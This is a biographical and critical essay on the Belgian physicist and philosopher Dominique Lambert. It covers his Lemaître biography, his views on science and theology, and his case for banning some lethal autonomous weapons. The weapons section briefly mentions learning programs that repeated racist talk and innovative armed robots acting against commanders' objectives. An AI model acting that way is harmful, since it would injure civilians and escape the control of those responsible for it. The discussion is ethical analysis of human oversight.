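# Dominique Lambert, physicist, philosopher of science and ethicist of robotics

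## Training in physics and philosophy, and a career at Namur

Dominique Lambert (born in Namur on 10 September 1960) is a Belgian physicist, philosopher and historian of science at the Université de Namur. He wrote the first detailed biography of Georges Lemaître, the Belgian priest and physicist who proposed what became the Big Bang theory. Since the 2010s he has also written on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once switched on, can select and attack targets without a human intervening.

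States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The discussion relies heavily on international humanitarian law, which limits conduct in war and, among other things, obliges fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, participates in the discussion and has a mission to the United Nations in Geneva. Lambert spoke at the first United Nations expert meeting on LAWS and wrote the main essays in a 2017 book that the Holy See's mission helped to prepare.

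It is unusual to find a historian of cosmology among diplomats and lawyers. Lambert's Catholic commitments partly explain his presence there. In *Il faut maintenir l'humain au cœur des technologies*, an interview with Hayois (2020), he said that working with the Holy See's mission let him test his research against what diplomats and engineers face. Unlike most diplomats and lawyers, he had also long been familiar with mathematical logic, particularly the question of what a fixed set of rules can and cannot settle. He told Hayois that peace depends on acts of generosity and forgiveness, which are hard to translate into algorithms.

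### Two doctorates at Louvain

Lambert traced his interest in science to the laboratory of his secondary school in Namur, when he was fourteen or fifteen. He told Hayois that he chose physics because he was fascinated by Einstein's relativity and by the search for one theory that would unify all physical phenomena. Looking back, he thought that his questions had been about the nature of things, and so had been philosophical from the start.

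Lambert took all his degrees at the Université catholique de Louvain, alternating between physics and philosophy: theothe­oretical physics in 1984, a licence in philosophy (roughly a master's degree) in 1986, a doctorate in physics in 1988 and a second doctorate, in philosophy, in 1996. The philosopher Jean Ladrière directed the second, according to the University of Namur's *Dominique Lambert* page. Between the two doctorates, Feltz and Lambert (1994) published a book on the mind–body problem, the question of how thought and experience relate to the brain. The book is an early sign of an interest that matters for his later work on robots, where much depends on what a person has that a machine lacks.

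### Ladrière and the limits of formal systems

Ladrière (1921–2007) studied mathematics and philosophy at Louvain and later held a chair there in the philosophy of science and of nature. He supervised more than a hundred doctoral theses, according to UCLouvain's *Jean Ladrière*. His Friday seminars covered cybernetics, evolutionary theory and theories of justice, according to the university's *Tribute to Prof. Jean Ladrière*. He made his name with his 1957 book, *Les limitations internes des formalismes* ("The internal limitations of formalisms"). Its subtitle, given in full on the Cahiers pour l'Analyse's *Jean Ladrière (1921–2007)* page, describes the book as a study of what Gödel's theorem and related theorems mean for the foundations of mathematics.

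A formal system consists of symbols, rules for combining them into sentences, axioms, and mechanical rules for deriving one sentence from others. In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to put all of mathematics into this form and then prove that it could never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that the plan must fail for any consistent system that contains ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list.

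Gödel gave every sentence and proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then built an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system did contain a proof of G, it could check that proof and derive the opposite of G, contradicting itself. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true. Mathematicians can add G as an axiom, but the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so on without end. Gödel also showed that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

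These limits always apply to a particular system. In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, using a principle from outside arithmetic. Ladrière knew this side of the subject well, having translated Gentzen with his colleague Robert Feys, as the logician Paul Gochet recounts in his obituary of Ladrière (Gochet (2012), *Jean Ladrière (1921–2007)*). Ladrière held that formal languages open up areas of meaning that people could not reach otherwise.

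Lambert lectured on the limits of formal languages at the Gregorian University in Rome in 2003–04, and he later used those limits to argue against proposals to program ethics into a machine. In 2012, he and his Namur colleague Bertrand Hespel contributed one of the articles on logic to an issue of the journal Logique et Analyse dedicated to Ladrière's memory.

Ladrière left Lambert a second theme, the autonomy of technology. In *Les enjeux de la rationalité* (1977), a book on what science and technology do to cultures, Ladrière argued that the two together produce an increasingly autonomous structure, and he judged its effects from the standpoint of ethics and aesthetics. He meant that technology as a whole develops by its own logic whatever individuals may want, which is different from the autonomy of a robot that picks its own targets. Still, a student of Ladrière who came to armed robots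 in the 2010s already had a way of asking who remains in charge. Lambert complained to Hayois that machines can become a screen behind which people hide their intentions and their responsibility.

### Metaphysics, and why mathematics fits the world

In 1996, the year of his second doctorate, Lambert published *Au cœur des sciences: une métaphysique rigoureuse* ("At the heart of the sciences: a rigorous metaphysics"). Metaphysics is the study of what exists at the most general level, and of why anything exists at all. Lambert thinks scientific work itself keeps raising metaphysical questions, though many scientists regard metaphysics as a leftover from before science. A cosmologist, for example, assumes that the universe exists and studies how it developed. It is reasonable for that work to lead to the question of why there is a universe, but no measurement can help answer it, because every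 measurement presupposes that something exists to measure. Lambert told Pentin (2013), in *Why Science Needs Catholicism*, that science raises coherent questions about existence, meaning and value that lie beyond its own methods.

As evidence, he mentioned that many great scientists, including Nobel laureates, go on to write philosophical books, which he called "a clue that science is not self-sufficient". The clue is fairly weak, because the books show only that scientists are drawn to such questions, and people can be drawn to questions that have no answer. A stricter empiricist would add that a question no possible observation could settle is not a real question. Ladrière answered a similar objection by denying that a theory's content comes down to the experiences that confirm it, since scientists use theories to anticipate experience and theories shape what they look for. If he was right,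 science already contains more than observation, though getting from there to metaphysics takes a further step.

Lambert's training in physics and his training in philosophy both bear on the question of why mathematics fits the physical world. The physicist Eugene Wigner made the puzzle famous in 1960 when he wrote of the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in the natural sciences. Mathematicians often develop a structure for its own sake, and physicists find decades later that it seems to describe nature. In 2001–02 Lambert taught an advanced course at Louvain on one of the standard examples, fibre bundles, which are geometrical objects made by attaching a space to every point of another space. Mathematicians had worked out much of the theory of fibre bundles by the middle of the twentieth century, but it became common knowledge among physicists only in the 1970s that their theories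 of the forces between particles had the same structure.

Lambert's own explanation of why we can understand the world is theological. Lambert (2013), *The experience of God through creation*, an outline for a seminar in Rome, starts from the unity that science has found in nature. All matter is made of the same few families of particles and obeys four fundamental interactions, and all living things share the same chemical building blocks. He also cited the "marvelous effectiveness" of mathematics. He argued that minds can understand a world so unified, and reasoned from this intelligibility to an Intelligence behind it. The Christian doctrine of creation, he wrote, explains the surprising fact that we understand the world, because it traces the world to a Logos, the divine reason.

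The outline is brief here and omits at least two rival explanations. First, people invented a good part of mathematics, such as Newton's calculus, to describe nature, and physicists keep the mathematics that works and forget the rest, so some of the fit between mathematics and nature is due to selection. Second, creatures able to wonder about the order of the world could hardly have evolved in a world without any. Neither explains why the regularities run so deep, or why equations devised for planets and magnets led physicists on to atoms and galaxies. But a sceptic can object that the Logos also leaves order unexplained, since it accounts for one kind by supposing another.

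In *The Quest for Intelligibility as Mediation Between Science and Theology* (2025), Lambert and Michał Oleksowicz, a philosopher at Toruń in Poland, define intelligibility more carefully. They call the world intelligible in an "ontic" sense if there is a reality that minds can know, and in an "epistemic" sense if people have concepts that partly grasp it. Epistemic intelligibility depends on ontic intelligibility, because concepts can't capture an order that doesn't exist. The reverse does not hold, so they can call the world intelligible without claiming that everything in it is intelligible to us.

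This commits Lambert and Oleksowicz to realism about truth, the view that a statement can be true whether or not anyone can find out. In their example, either Copernicus was singing Christmas carols at four in the afternoon on 25 December 1539 or he was not, though nobody alive can check. They acknowledge that philosophers who tie truth to what people could justify asserting, as the British philosopher Michael Dummett was inclined to do, would reject the example. Gödel's sentence G is similar, since it is true in a system that cannot prove it. The argument, made years apart from Lambert's work on robots, explains much of his distrust of the idea that a procedure could take in the whole of a situation.

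### Posts at Namur

Lambert made his career in Namur, his home town. He became a full professor at the University of Namur, which lists him as a member of both the faculty of sciences and the faculty of philosophy and letters. He has also taught logic and the philosophy of nature at Namur's diocesan seminary, and has coordinated the editorial board of the *Revue des Questions Scientifiques*, a Belgian journal on the sciences and their history and philosophy. The Royal Academy of Belgium elected him to its Class of Sciences on 9 April 2005, although most of his books by then were on history and philosophy. King Philippe made him a baron in July 2016.

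Lambert has presided over the ethics committee of the Maison Saint-François, a palliative care centre in Namur, and this post may explain more about his ethics than his more prominent ones. In 2000–01 he taught an ethics seminar to trainees in intensive care and emergency medicine, and from 2013 he took part in a Namur research project on vulnerability. He told Hayois that places such as the palliative centre had taught him more than the books that formed his philosophy. He had dealt with life-and-death decisions in medical care well before he wrote about machines that might make them.

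Lambert taught ten courses in 2022–23, ranging from logic for law students to physics for philosophers. He taught one the following year and two in 2025–26, on scientific cosmology and on the history of science and astronomy.

### Current work in quantum physics

Lambert continues to do research, some of it in physics. In a 2024 article in *Physical Review D*, he and W. Dhelonga-Biarufu applied a technique from quantum measurement to cosmology. From December 2023 to July 2025, he, Hespel and the physicist Yves Caudano ran a seminar on reformulating quantum theory in terms of topos theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. The University of Namur lists him as a contributor to a conference on geometry in quantum physics in May 2026.

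*Exploring weak value arguments and Bargmann invariants in N-level quantum systems* (Ballesteros Ferraz, Lambert and Caudano, 2022) is a good example of the work. The paper, first posted in November 2022 and published in the *Journal of Physics A* in May 2025, is about "weak values". A weak value is what physicists get when they measure a quantum system so gently that they barely disturb it, then keep only the runs in which the system ends up in a state they chose beforehand. The three authors found a way to draw one part of this quantity as angles on an ordinary sphere.

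A quantity that can only come out as +1 or −1 can have a weak value of 100 if the chosen final state is almost incompatible with the starting state, but only about one run in ten thousand then passes the selection. Experimenters use these large values to amplify tiny signals. A weak value is also a complex number, so it has a direction as well as a size, and the direction is harder to picture. For the simplest quantum system, which has two levels, the direction corresponds to the area of a triangle on a sphere. Nobody can visualise the spaces that describe larger systems, but in the 1930s the Italian physicist Ettore Majorana showed how to represent a system with N levels by N−1 points on the same sphere. Researchers had already used his method for measurements with a yes-or-no answer when Ballesteros Ferraz and colleagues extended it to every quantity with discrete values, including spin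 and energy, so that the direction becomes a sum of N−1 such areas.

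## Lemaître's biographer, and his view of science and theology

Georges Lemaître (1894–1966) studied engineering at Louvain, fought in the Belgian artillery in the First World War and became a priest in 1923. He then spent two years in England and the United States learning the new relativistic astronomy, first with the British astrophysicist Arthur Eddington. In 1927 he argued that space is expanding, which explains why distant galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distances. Einstein had assumed that the universe as a whole does not change. In a short note in *Nature* in 1931, Lemaître proposed that everything came from a single quantum, the "primeval atom". Astronomers had no direct evidence of a dense early universe until 1965, when Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected the radiation it had left behind. Lemaître heard of the discovery a few days before he died.

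### The biography and its reviewers

Lambert's biography of Lemaître, *Un atome d'univers*, was published in 2000, and an English translation, *The Atom of the Universe*, followed in 2015. Lemaître's collaborator Odon Godart had published a 28-page journal article about Lemaître's life in 1984, but Lambert's book is far longer, at 484 pages in English. Lambert drew heavily on archives, including Lemaître's own papers at Louvain, to trace Lemaître's religious life alongside his physics.

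As a soldier, Lemaître had written an essay on the opening verses of Genesis, *Les trois premières paroles de Dieu* ("God's first three words"). He read the verses almost as a description of physical events, in which light came first and matter gradually condensed out of it. A friend noted in April 1917 that Lemaître was going to change all of science. The French writer Léon Bloy, whom Lemaître visited on leave, persuaded him to drop the project. Lambert also described Lemaître's membership of the Amis de Jésus ("Friends of Jesus"), which Lemaître did not discuss with outsiders. Members of the fraternity took vows, including one of poverty, that diocesan priests do not usually take.

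Lambert thinks that the central image of the wartime essay survived in Lemaître's physics. In *Religious interferences at the origin of cosmology*, Lambert (2018) traces it through three papers. Lemaître ended the 1927 paper by abruptly suggesting that the pressure of light had set off the expansion. In 1930 he wrote that light might have been the first state of matter, borrowing the American physicist Robert Millikan's idea that particles condense out of radiation. In 1931 he proposed the single quantum. Lambert says only that the image "probably" played a role, and this caution is sensible, since Millikan's hypothesis could have suggested the same thing without any influence from Genesis. Lemaître wrote the 1931 note in response to an article in which Eddington called the notion of a beginning repugnant. He answered that physics could describe a beginning in its own terms.

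Lambert has given different dates for the end of Lemaître's biblical physics. In the 2018 article, he credits Bloy's advice during the war. In *Monseigneur Georges Lemaître et le débat entre la cosmologie et la foi* (1997), he found that Lemaître still had a simple conciliatory attitude from 1920 to 1923. In *Between "creation" and "commencement"*, a lecture at the Collège de France, he put the break in 1929, after stormy exchanges with Bloy and meetings with Eddington and other English-speaking scientists. The dates are compatible if Lemaître was slow to take Bloy's advice, but in that case Bloy deserves less of the credit. According to the conference report *Black Holes, Gravitational Waves and Space-Time Singularities Lemaitre Conference 2024* (2026), Lambert now also traces the primeval atom to Lemaître's work on quantum theory in 1930–31, and points out that Lemaître described it at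 different times as a state prior to space and time, a giant nucleus and an initial singularity.

This research earned Lambert recognition before his book appeared. He shared the 1999 prize of the Fondation Georges Lemaître with the French astrophysicist Jean-Pierre Luminet, according to his university, UNamur. In *Big Bang Cosmology and Religious Thought* (2023), Luminet calls him the best specialist on religion in Lemaître's work. The cosmologist James Peebles wrote the preface to the English edition of Lambert's book.

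Robert Kirshner, a Harvard astronomer, reviewed the biography for *Physics Today* under the book's own title, *The Atom of the Universe* (Kirshner, 2016). He called it exhaustive and praised its use of archives, but suspected that physicists would care less for the details of Lemaître's religious training. He also disagreed with Lambert about Lemaître's 1927 paper, published in French in the annals of a Brussels scientific society. Lambert thought that publishing there had done Lemaître no harm, and Kirshner replied that English-speaking scientists were plainly not reading that journal.

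Kirshner seems to be right about the first few years. Einstein had read the paper by October 1927, but only because a friend gave it to him. Eddington, who had taught Lemaître, took it up only in 1930. For the longer run, Kirshner himself put less weight on language. Lemaître stopped doing original work in cosmology by the mid-1930s, and he had no school of students to build on his work and cite it.

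The reviewer for *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, also praised the book highly in *Review of the book The Atom of the Universe* (2016), but noted that Lambert had missed a witness. The philosopher Ernan McMullin attended Lemaître's graduate seminar in 1951 and remembered his reaction to a speech by the Pope.

### Pius XII's address of 1951

On 22 November 1951 Pope Pius XII addressed the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, of which Lemaître was a member. In the address, *The Proofs for the Existence of God* (Pius XII, 1951), he asked whether modern science strengthened two of Thomas Aquinas's arguments for God. One reasons from change in the world to a cause that does not itself change, and the other starts from the order in nature.

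Pius cited many examples of change, including the breakdown of atomic nuclei. By the law of entropy, the universe is also running out of usable energy, which suggested to him that it had a "mighty beginning" a finite time ago. To date that beginning, he estimated from the speeds of the galaxies that their matter had been packed together between one and ten billion years ago, and he put the age of the oldest minerals and meteorites at about five billion years. In the most famous passage, he said that science seemed to have become a witness to the *Fiat lux*, the "Let there be light" of Genesis. He did not name Lemaître, but the allusion was obvious.

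The address upset Lemaître for several reasons, according to *Pius XII and the discourse Un'Ora*, a page from UCLouvain's archives. His theory was unproven, and he had spent years trying to dispel the suspicion that he did physics to prove God's existence. The Pope had also drawn on a book by the mathematician Edmund Whittaker, who treated "beginning" and "creation" as the same thing.

Lambert's account of Lemaître's thinking depends on the difference between "creation" and "beginning". Lemaître had learned from Aquinas's followers to think of creation as God's giving existence to the world, a dependence that would hold even if the world had always existed. A "natural beginning", in Lemaître's phrase, is just the earliest state that physicists can describe. In a text from the late 1930s he allowed that something might have come before it. An earlier universe could have contracted almost to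 nothing, wiping out every trace of what it contained. Physicists could not tell such a restart from a true start, and whether God created the world was a question for philosophy. In 1958 he told a conference of physicists that his theory left a materialist free to deny God.

McMullin's memory fits this account well. He recalled Lemaître storming into class on his return from Rome, insisting that the model was very tentative and that nobody could exclude an earlier phase of contraction. But McMullin published the story thirty years later, and it is hard to reconcile with *The Pius XII - Lemaître Affair*, in which Tanzella-Nitti writes that Lemaître missed the meeting because he had scientific engagements elsewhere.

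Even less is documented about what happened next. In the popular version, Lemaître went to see the Pope and corrected him before Pius spoke to the International Astronomical Union in September 1952. Luminet presents this more or less as fact. Giuseppe Tanzella-Nitti, a theologian in Rome, and Gionti, in *God and the Big-Bang* (2023), agree that Lemaître and the Pope met, with help from the Jesuit astronomer Daniel O'Connell, but both say that nobody knows what they discussed. UCLouvain says only that some people have suggested Lemaître may have approached the Pope through O'Connell.

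In *Discours du Pape Pie XII aux participants au Congrès mondial d'astronomie*, Pius XII (1952) told the astronomers that exploring the cosmos leads the mind to philosophy. He didn't mention the primeval atom, but in a passage that Luminet quotes, he still described the human mind as a kind of spectator at events on "the very morning of creation". If Lemaître had asked him to stop confusing the beginning with creation, the Pope only partly complied.

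Historians also disagree about whether Pius had made a mistake at all. *Cosmology and Philosophy* (2025) describes the address as the greatest error of "concordism", the attempt to match scientific findings with statements of faith. Gionti, a Jesuit at the Vatican Observatory, also calls it concordist. Lambert finds "no real concordism" in it. On his reading, Pius used physics only to give Aquinas's argument from change a better starting point, and the argument itself remained philosophical. Lambert adds that Lemaître agreed, citing his 1963 remark that the Pope had been on his own ground and that the address had nothing to do with Lemaître's theories. By then Lemaître was president of the Pope's academy, so he had good reason to be tactful.

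Lambert is right about the plan of the address, and Pius did say that natural science cannot explain where matter came from. But Pius did not always keep to the plan. He said that the evidence about the direction of change went beyond "a mere confirmation" and came close to being a physical argument in its own right. In another passage, which Luminet quotes, he said that science had confirmed, with the concreteness of physical proofs, when the world came from its Creator's hands. This amounts to dating the creation, which Lemaître thought physics could not do.

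Lambert also defends Pius's attack on the steady-state theory. Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle had proposed in the late 1940s that new matter continually appears as the universe expands, so that it always looks the same and never began. Pius dismissed such hypotheses as gratuitous. Lambert argues that the theory served only a materialist belief in an eternal universe, and that the discovery of the cosmic microwave background in 1965 proved the Pope right.

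The theory was wrong, but Lambert is unfair to it. A simple calculation from the expansion rate that Pius quoted gives the universe an age of about two billion years, less than half the age he gave for the oldest minerals. Astronomers therefore had a scientific reason to look for a universe without a beginning. Lemaître avoided the problem by supposing that the expansion had once almost stalled.

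### Merging, separating or linking the two

Lambert had already set out his general view in *Sciences et théologie* (1999), which appeared in Portuguese, Croatian and Italian, according to the Collège de France's *Dominique Lambert • Bibliographie* (2014). Tanzella-Nitti, who also thinks critics have misread the 1951 address, wrote the preface to the Italian edition. In 2000 Lambert won the prize of the European Society for the Study of Science and Theology (ESSSAT).

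In the book, Lambert distinguishes three ways science and theology can relate. Concordism puts them on the same level and blurs their differences, as the young Lemaître did when he found physics in Genesis. "Discordism" separates them so completely that neither can contribute to the other. Lambert defends "articulation", in which each keeps its own methods but philosophy links the two, because both concern the same reality.

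Lambert and Oleksowicz argue for articulation in their article on intelligibility. In Lambert's view, scientists cannot avoid metaphysical questions, and theologians can explain what believers hold only by using general concepts such as being, time, person and history. Both are therefore already doing philosophy, and they can meet there even though physics and doctrine never meet directly.

When science and theology meet, each can correct the other. Kant had argued that science could not study the beginning of time. Lambert and Oleksowicz reply that Lemaître described such a beginning in the terms of relativity, thermodynamics and quantum theory. Lemaître's own reasoning makes this only a partial refutation, because he showed that a physical theory can include a beginning but denied that physicists could tell whether that beginning was absolute. The theological idea of creation, in turn,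 shows why the Big Bang cannot be the creation. Creation is supposed to explain why anything exists, and the first state of the universe is already something that exists.

Lambert finds the same method in Catholics who wrote about evolution. The French Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin compared science and religion to two meridians, which must be kept apart but meet at a pole. Lambert also helped edit an unpublished 1921 manuscript on human evolution by Henry de Dorlodot, a priest and geologist at Louvain who accepted Darwinism. As Lambert and Oleksowicz explain it, Dorlodot's "Christian naturalism" keeps natural causes distinct from God's action as the first cause.

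Lambert and Oleksowicz go on to argue that science is converging on theology, though only by analogy. Cosmologists and biologists now describe a world with a history, and Christians think in terms of a history of salvation. But the analogy is loose, because Marxists also believe that history has a direction and could claim the same convergence.

In his interview with Pentin, Lambert said that a religious view should leave the results of science alone and make the world more intelligible. By this standard, literal creationism fails because it contradicts biology. He also criticised the biologist and atheist Richard Dawkins for giving science a metaphysical power that it does not have.

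The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that science should keep to facts and religion to meaning and values. Someone who agrees with Gould can argue against Lambert from a principle he accepts, Lemaître's view that science is the same for believers and unbelievers. If so, whatever philosophers connect to theology is one interpretation of the science among several, and the science itself does not support theology. The connection is also risky because theories change. A theologian who had tied creation to the primeval atom in 1951 would have been relying on a theory that most physicists doubted.

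Lambert's best reply to Gould is that science and theology cannot be completely separated. Anyone who says that God made each species separately is making a claim about biology, and biologists can show that it is false. This is a good answer, but it shows only that theologians must not contradict science, not that science leads towards theology.

Gionti thinks that Lemaître himself kept science and theology on separate, parallel planes. Lambert points to remarks that suggest otherwise. In 1936, Lemaître said that a believer may have an advantage in research because he knows that the puzzle has a solution. In 1958, he told the physicists that cosmology did have meaning for philosophy. When a colleague asked in the 1960s where the primeval atom came from, he answered that of course God had created it. These remarks show that Lemaître connected his faith and his physics in his mind. They are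 weaker evidence that he had a theory of the connection, and that theory may owe more to Lambert than to Lemaître.

Other critics believe that science and religion conflict. Church Life Journal's *A Catholic History of the Fake Conflict Between Science and Religion* describes this view, which the journal rejects, as the belief that the two are rival ways of explaining the universe. Dawkins has argued that a universe with a God would be very different from one without, so God's existence is a question of evidence like any other. From this standpoint, Lambert's examples look one-sided, because biologists made theologians give up the separate creation of species, but he gives no case in which theologians made biologists give up a result. He can answer that theology corrects bad philosophy, such as Eddington's assumption that any beginning would be a creation, though a careful atheist could have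 made the same correction.

Lambert also argues from history that faith can help a scientist. Lemaître's faith gave him optimism, and his training in Aquinas left him free to consider a beginning of the universe, an idea Eddington could not accept. But Lambert's own research includes a counterexample. Millikan disliked the idea of a universe that runs down because it clashed with his Christian hopes for the end of the world. He proposed that new matter forms continually out of radiation, and wrongly took cosmic rays as evidence of this. His religious convictions led him to a false theory, just as Lambert thinks materialism led Hoyle to one. Lambert says that religious images like Lemaître's primordial light drop away once a theory is established, and that only logic and evidence then count.

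## Why he would ban some armed robots, and the objections

### Dubarle and the limits of formal systems

In *The Humanization of Robots*, Lambert returned in 2017 to the limits of formal languages, on which he had lectured in Rome. He wrote briefly that the internal limits of formal systems can prevent a machine from calculating the best moral choice, even in ideal situations. The wording echoes the title of Ladrière's book, but he relied on a recent paper by computer scientists in Darmstadt and cited neither Ladrière nor Gödel. He did not base the difference between people and machines on these limits, because he thought new kinds of machine might overcome some of them.

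For that difference Lambert turned to Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987), a French Dominican trained in mathematical logic who later became dean of philosophy at the Institut Catholique in Paris, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. In 1950 the *Revue des Questions Scientifiques*, which Lambert helps to edit, published Dubarle's article on whether thinking machines exist. Dubarle argued that a mind must conceive a machine and fix its rules before the machine can exist. This proves little, since people who write chess programs regularly lose to them. Dubarle added that human thought can always open up more possibilities than its data contain.

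Lambert restates this as a difference between innovating and creating. A machine can innovate by producing new information and even new programs, but it always follows rules, including rules for changing its rules. A person can step back and replace the whole framework, which is what Lambert means by creating.

### Four classes of robot

Arguments over the word "autonomy" hold up both the classification and the regulation of weapons, as de Rochegonde observed in *Deus ex machina* (2022). Lambert tries to get past them by asking which of four activities people control: programming the machine, piloting it, supervising the piloting, and directing what it learns. People are "in the loop" if they keep full and permanent control. They are "on the loop" if the machine pilots itself while they watch and can step in. They are "out of the loop" if they have handed over the piloting completely, though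 they may still control the programming and learning.

A *controlled* robot leaves people in charge of its programming, piloting and learning. A *supervised* robot pilots itself, but someone can intervene. An *autonomous* robot pilots itself and nobody can intervene. An *innovative* robot has programming or learning that no human supervises, so nobody knows everything it might do.

Innovative robots may also be supervised or autonomous, so Lambert grades supervision and autonomy as strong or weak. When people control a robot's programming and learning, its supervision is strong or its autonomy is weak. Without that control, the robot is innovative, and its supervision is weak or its autonomy is strong. Lambert himself places most military drones in the first row below. The other rows apply his definitions to typical cases.

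| Weapon | Place of the human | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely flown drone | In the loop | Controlled |
| Gun with fixed software that fires unless someone stops it | On the loop | Strongly supervised |
| Munition searching a fixed area with fixed software | Out of the loop | Weakly autonomous |
| The same munition retraining itself in flight | Out of the loop | Strongly autonomous, and so innovative |

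Lambert holds that meaningful human control requires at least strong supervision. He also warns that supervision can be an illusion. If a gun fires two seconds after it detects a target, the operator may only have time to watch the damage.

He argues that innovative weapons pose a special danger because even their programmers do not know everything the weapons might do. A weakly autonomous weapon can be more like a coin toss, which nobody can predict but which everyone knows will come up heads or tails. Its programmers may know every possible behaviour, and perhaps how likely each one is, without knowing which will occur.

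### A network trained and then frozen

A case that Lambert does not discuss exposes a gap in this scheme. Suppose engineers train a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, to recognise tanks. They choose the pictures, correct its mistakes, and stop its learning before installing it in a munition. People controlled the programming and the learning throughout, so the munition is weakly autonomous and not innovative. Yet nobody knows everything the network will do. Even if pictures are only 100 by 100 black or white dots, the number of possible pictures has more than 3,000 digits, and engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them. Researchers have also known since 2013 that changes too slight for a person to notice can make such networks mislabel a picture.

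Lambert could reply that the munition is still like the coin, because it either attacks an object in its area or leaves it alone, and tests show how often it makes mistakes. But "attacks an object" could mean attacking a tank or an ambulance, and the error rates hold only while the battlefield resembles the tests, so an enemy will try to make it differ. If such a coarse description were enough, even a munition that retrained itself would be predictable, provided a separate fixed circuit kept it inside its area.

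Lambert treats control over a machine's learning and knowledge of its behaviour as if they always went together. A ban on machines whose learning is uncontrolled would miss frozen networks, which no longer learn and are common in image recognition. Requiring complete knowledge of a machine's behaviour instead would ban nearly every weapon that relies on machine learning.

### Unpredictability and hidden responsibility

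Lambert's first argument for a ban is that an innovative weapon may leave its area or work against the objectives its commanders set. It might attack civilians because this brought a military advantage. A machine that learns from its surroundings also picks up whatever is common there, right or wrong. He mentions programs that soon repeated the racist talk they encountered. He thinks no responsible state would accept such weapons.

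One objection is that soldiers are unpredictable too. Lambert answers that people who break a rule have first grasped its meaning, which a program cannot do. But soldiers who massacre villagers usually understand the rule against it, so understanding a rule does not make people more predictable. It does give a reason to hold them responsible, and responsibility is the larger part of his case.

Lambert accepts that whoever orders a crime remains responsible for it, whatever tool they use. But he worries that in practice, after an attack on civilians, an army can blame a malfunction and experts can argue about the software until the trial collapses. Networks of connected machines make it even harder to establish who did what. He also opposed the European Parliament's 2017 proposal to study a legal status of "electronic persons" for robots, because such a status could hide the people behind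 them.

Better records would help investigators. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) recommended that every autonomous robot have a registered legal custodian and keep a digitally signed log. Investigators might learn more from such a log than from frightened witnesses. Lambert noted a similar benefit for augmented soldiers, whose equipment could record their crimes. But if nobody could have foreseen what the machine did, even a perfect log will not show that anyone chose it.

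A broader objection to bans, made in *Ethique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022), is that most war crimes come from the misuse of permitted weapons, so what matters is how a weapon is used, not the weapon itself. This is a good reason not to expect too much from any ban. It is less convincing for innovative weapons, because the person who launches one does not fully determine how it will be used.

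### The principle of anthropological consistency

Lambert bases these arguments on a general rule he calls the principle of anthropological consistency, which he also turned into a ten-point checklist. Under this rule, people may use technology only in ways that remain compatible, over the long term, with their idea of what a human person is, including the person's limits. He also calls it anthropological non-contradiction, because building a machine to serve people would be incoherent if the machine diminished them in body, mind or relationships.

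To apply the rule, Lambert needs an account of what a person is. He describes people as beings who reveal themselves in deliberate acts, take responsibility for them, live in fraternity with others, and are capable of compassion and forgiveness. When an army sends out an innovative robot, no human decides on the particular killing, even though the army seems to be acting. Lambert thinks the act therefore loses its human content.

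The rule binds only those who accept his account. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the well-being they produce, can use a robot that kills fewer people without contradicting themselves. Lambert could reply that criminal law also assumes that people choose their acts and are responsible for them, so this part of his account is not especially Catholic. It is harder to judge weapons by whether they leave room for forgiveness, because an artillery crew firing at a target twenty kilometres away has little room for it either.

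Some opponents of LAWS argue that being killed by a machine is an indignity. Lambert does not rely on this argument, because napalm dropped by a human pilot respects human dignity just as little. He objects instead to what happens to the attacker's act. Elsewhere in the essay he does say that a machine treats a person as a number, which is close to the argument he set aside. Still, he was right to set it aside, since victims have little reason to care whether a person or a program aimed the bomb.

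### What the ban would cover

Lambert insists that states should prohibit the development of innovative armed robots in all cases. By his definitions, these include weakly supervised robots, which a person can stop but whose programming or learning nobody controls. The editorial in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, the volume that contains his essay, is more cautious and recommends considering a ban on machines whose programming, piloting and learning all lack human supervision.

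He is less clear about weakly autonomous weapons, such as the munition with fixed software. He writes that people cannot delegate vital decisions to objects, which seems to rule it out, but the firm ban in his conclusion covers only innovative weapons. He came closer to an answer in *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022), where he accepted purely defensive robots, even against swarm attacks, provided that military and political intentions limit what they can do and that responsibility remains traceable. He still warned against unsupervised learning. The status of an attacking munition with fixed software remains uncertain.

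### Arkin's case for lawful robots

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against those laws and block any that broke them. Robots also have no need to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. *Robots létaux autonomes* adds that robots feel no fear, frustration or desire for revenge, and cites the massacre at Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 civilians in November 2005.

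In *Conscience artificielle et monde militaire*, de Boisboissel (2019) doubts that machines can have a conscience, but concedes that a robot, which feels no stress or anger, might follow the law better than a soldier if programmers can turn the law into algorithms.

Lambert grants that a well-programmed machine might avoid reprisals against civilians in some cases, but replies that it could also malfunction or give too much weight to military advantage. He is more troubled by a loss of confidence in human beings. He believes that moral training can prevent torture and rape even in extreme conditions, and he compares a well-trained soldier to a fuse that cuts off the current of violence.

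Both sides make an uneven comparison. Arkin compared real soldiers with robots that nobody had yet built, and Lambert compares fallible software with soldiers who have had the training he recommends. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by giving soldiers, robots, and soldiers advised by software the same scenes and information, then counting the unlawful attacks. The scenes should include opponents who try to deceive the machine, and Lambert's example of a fighter surrendering with a gun still in his hand. Studies of troops before and after moral training would test Lambert's confidence in soldiers.

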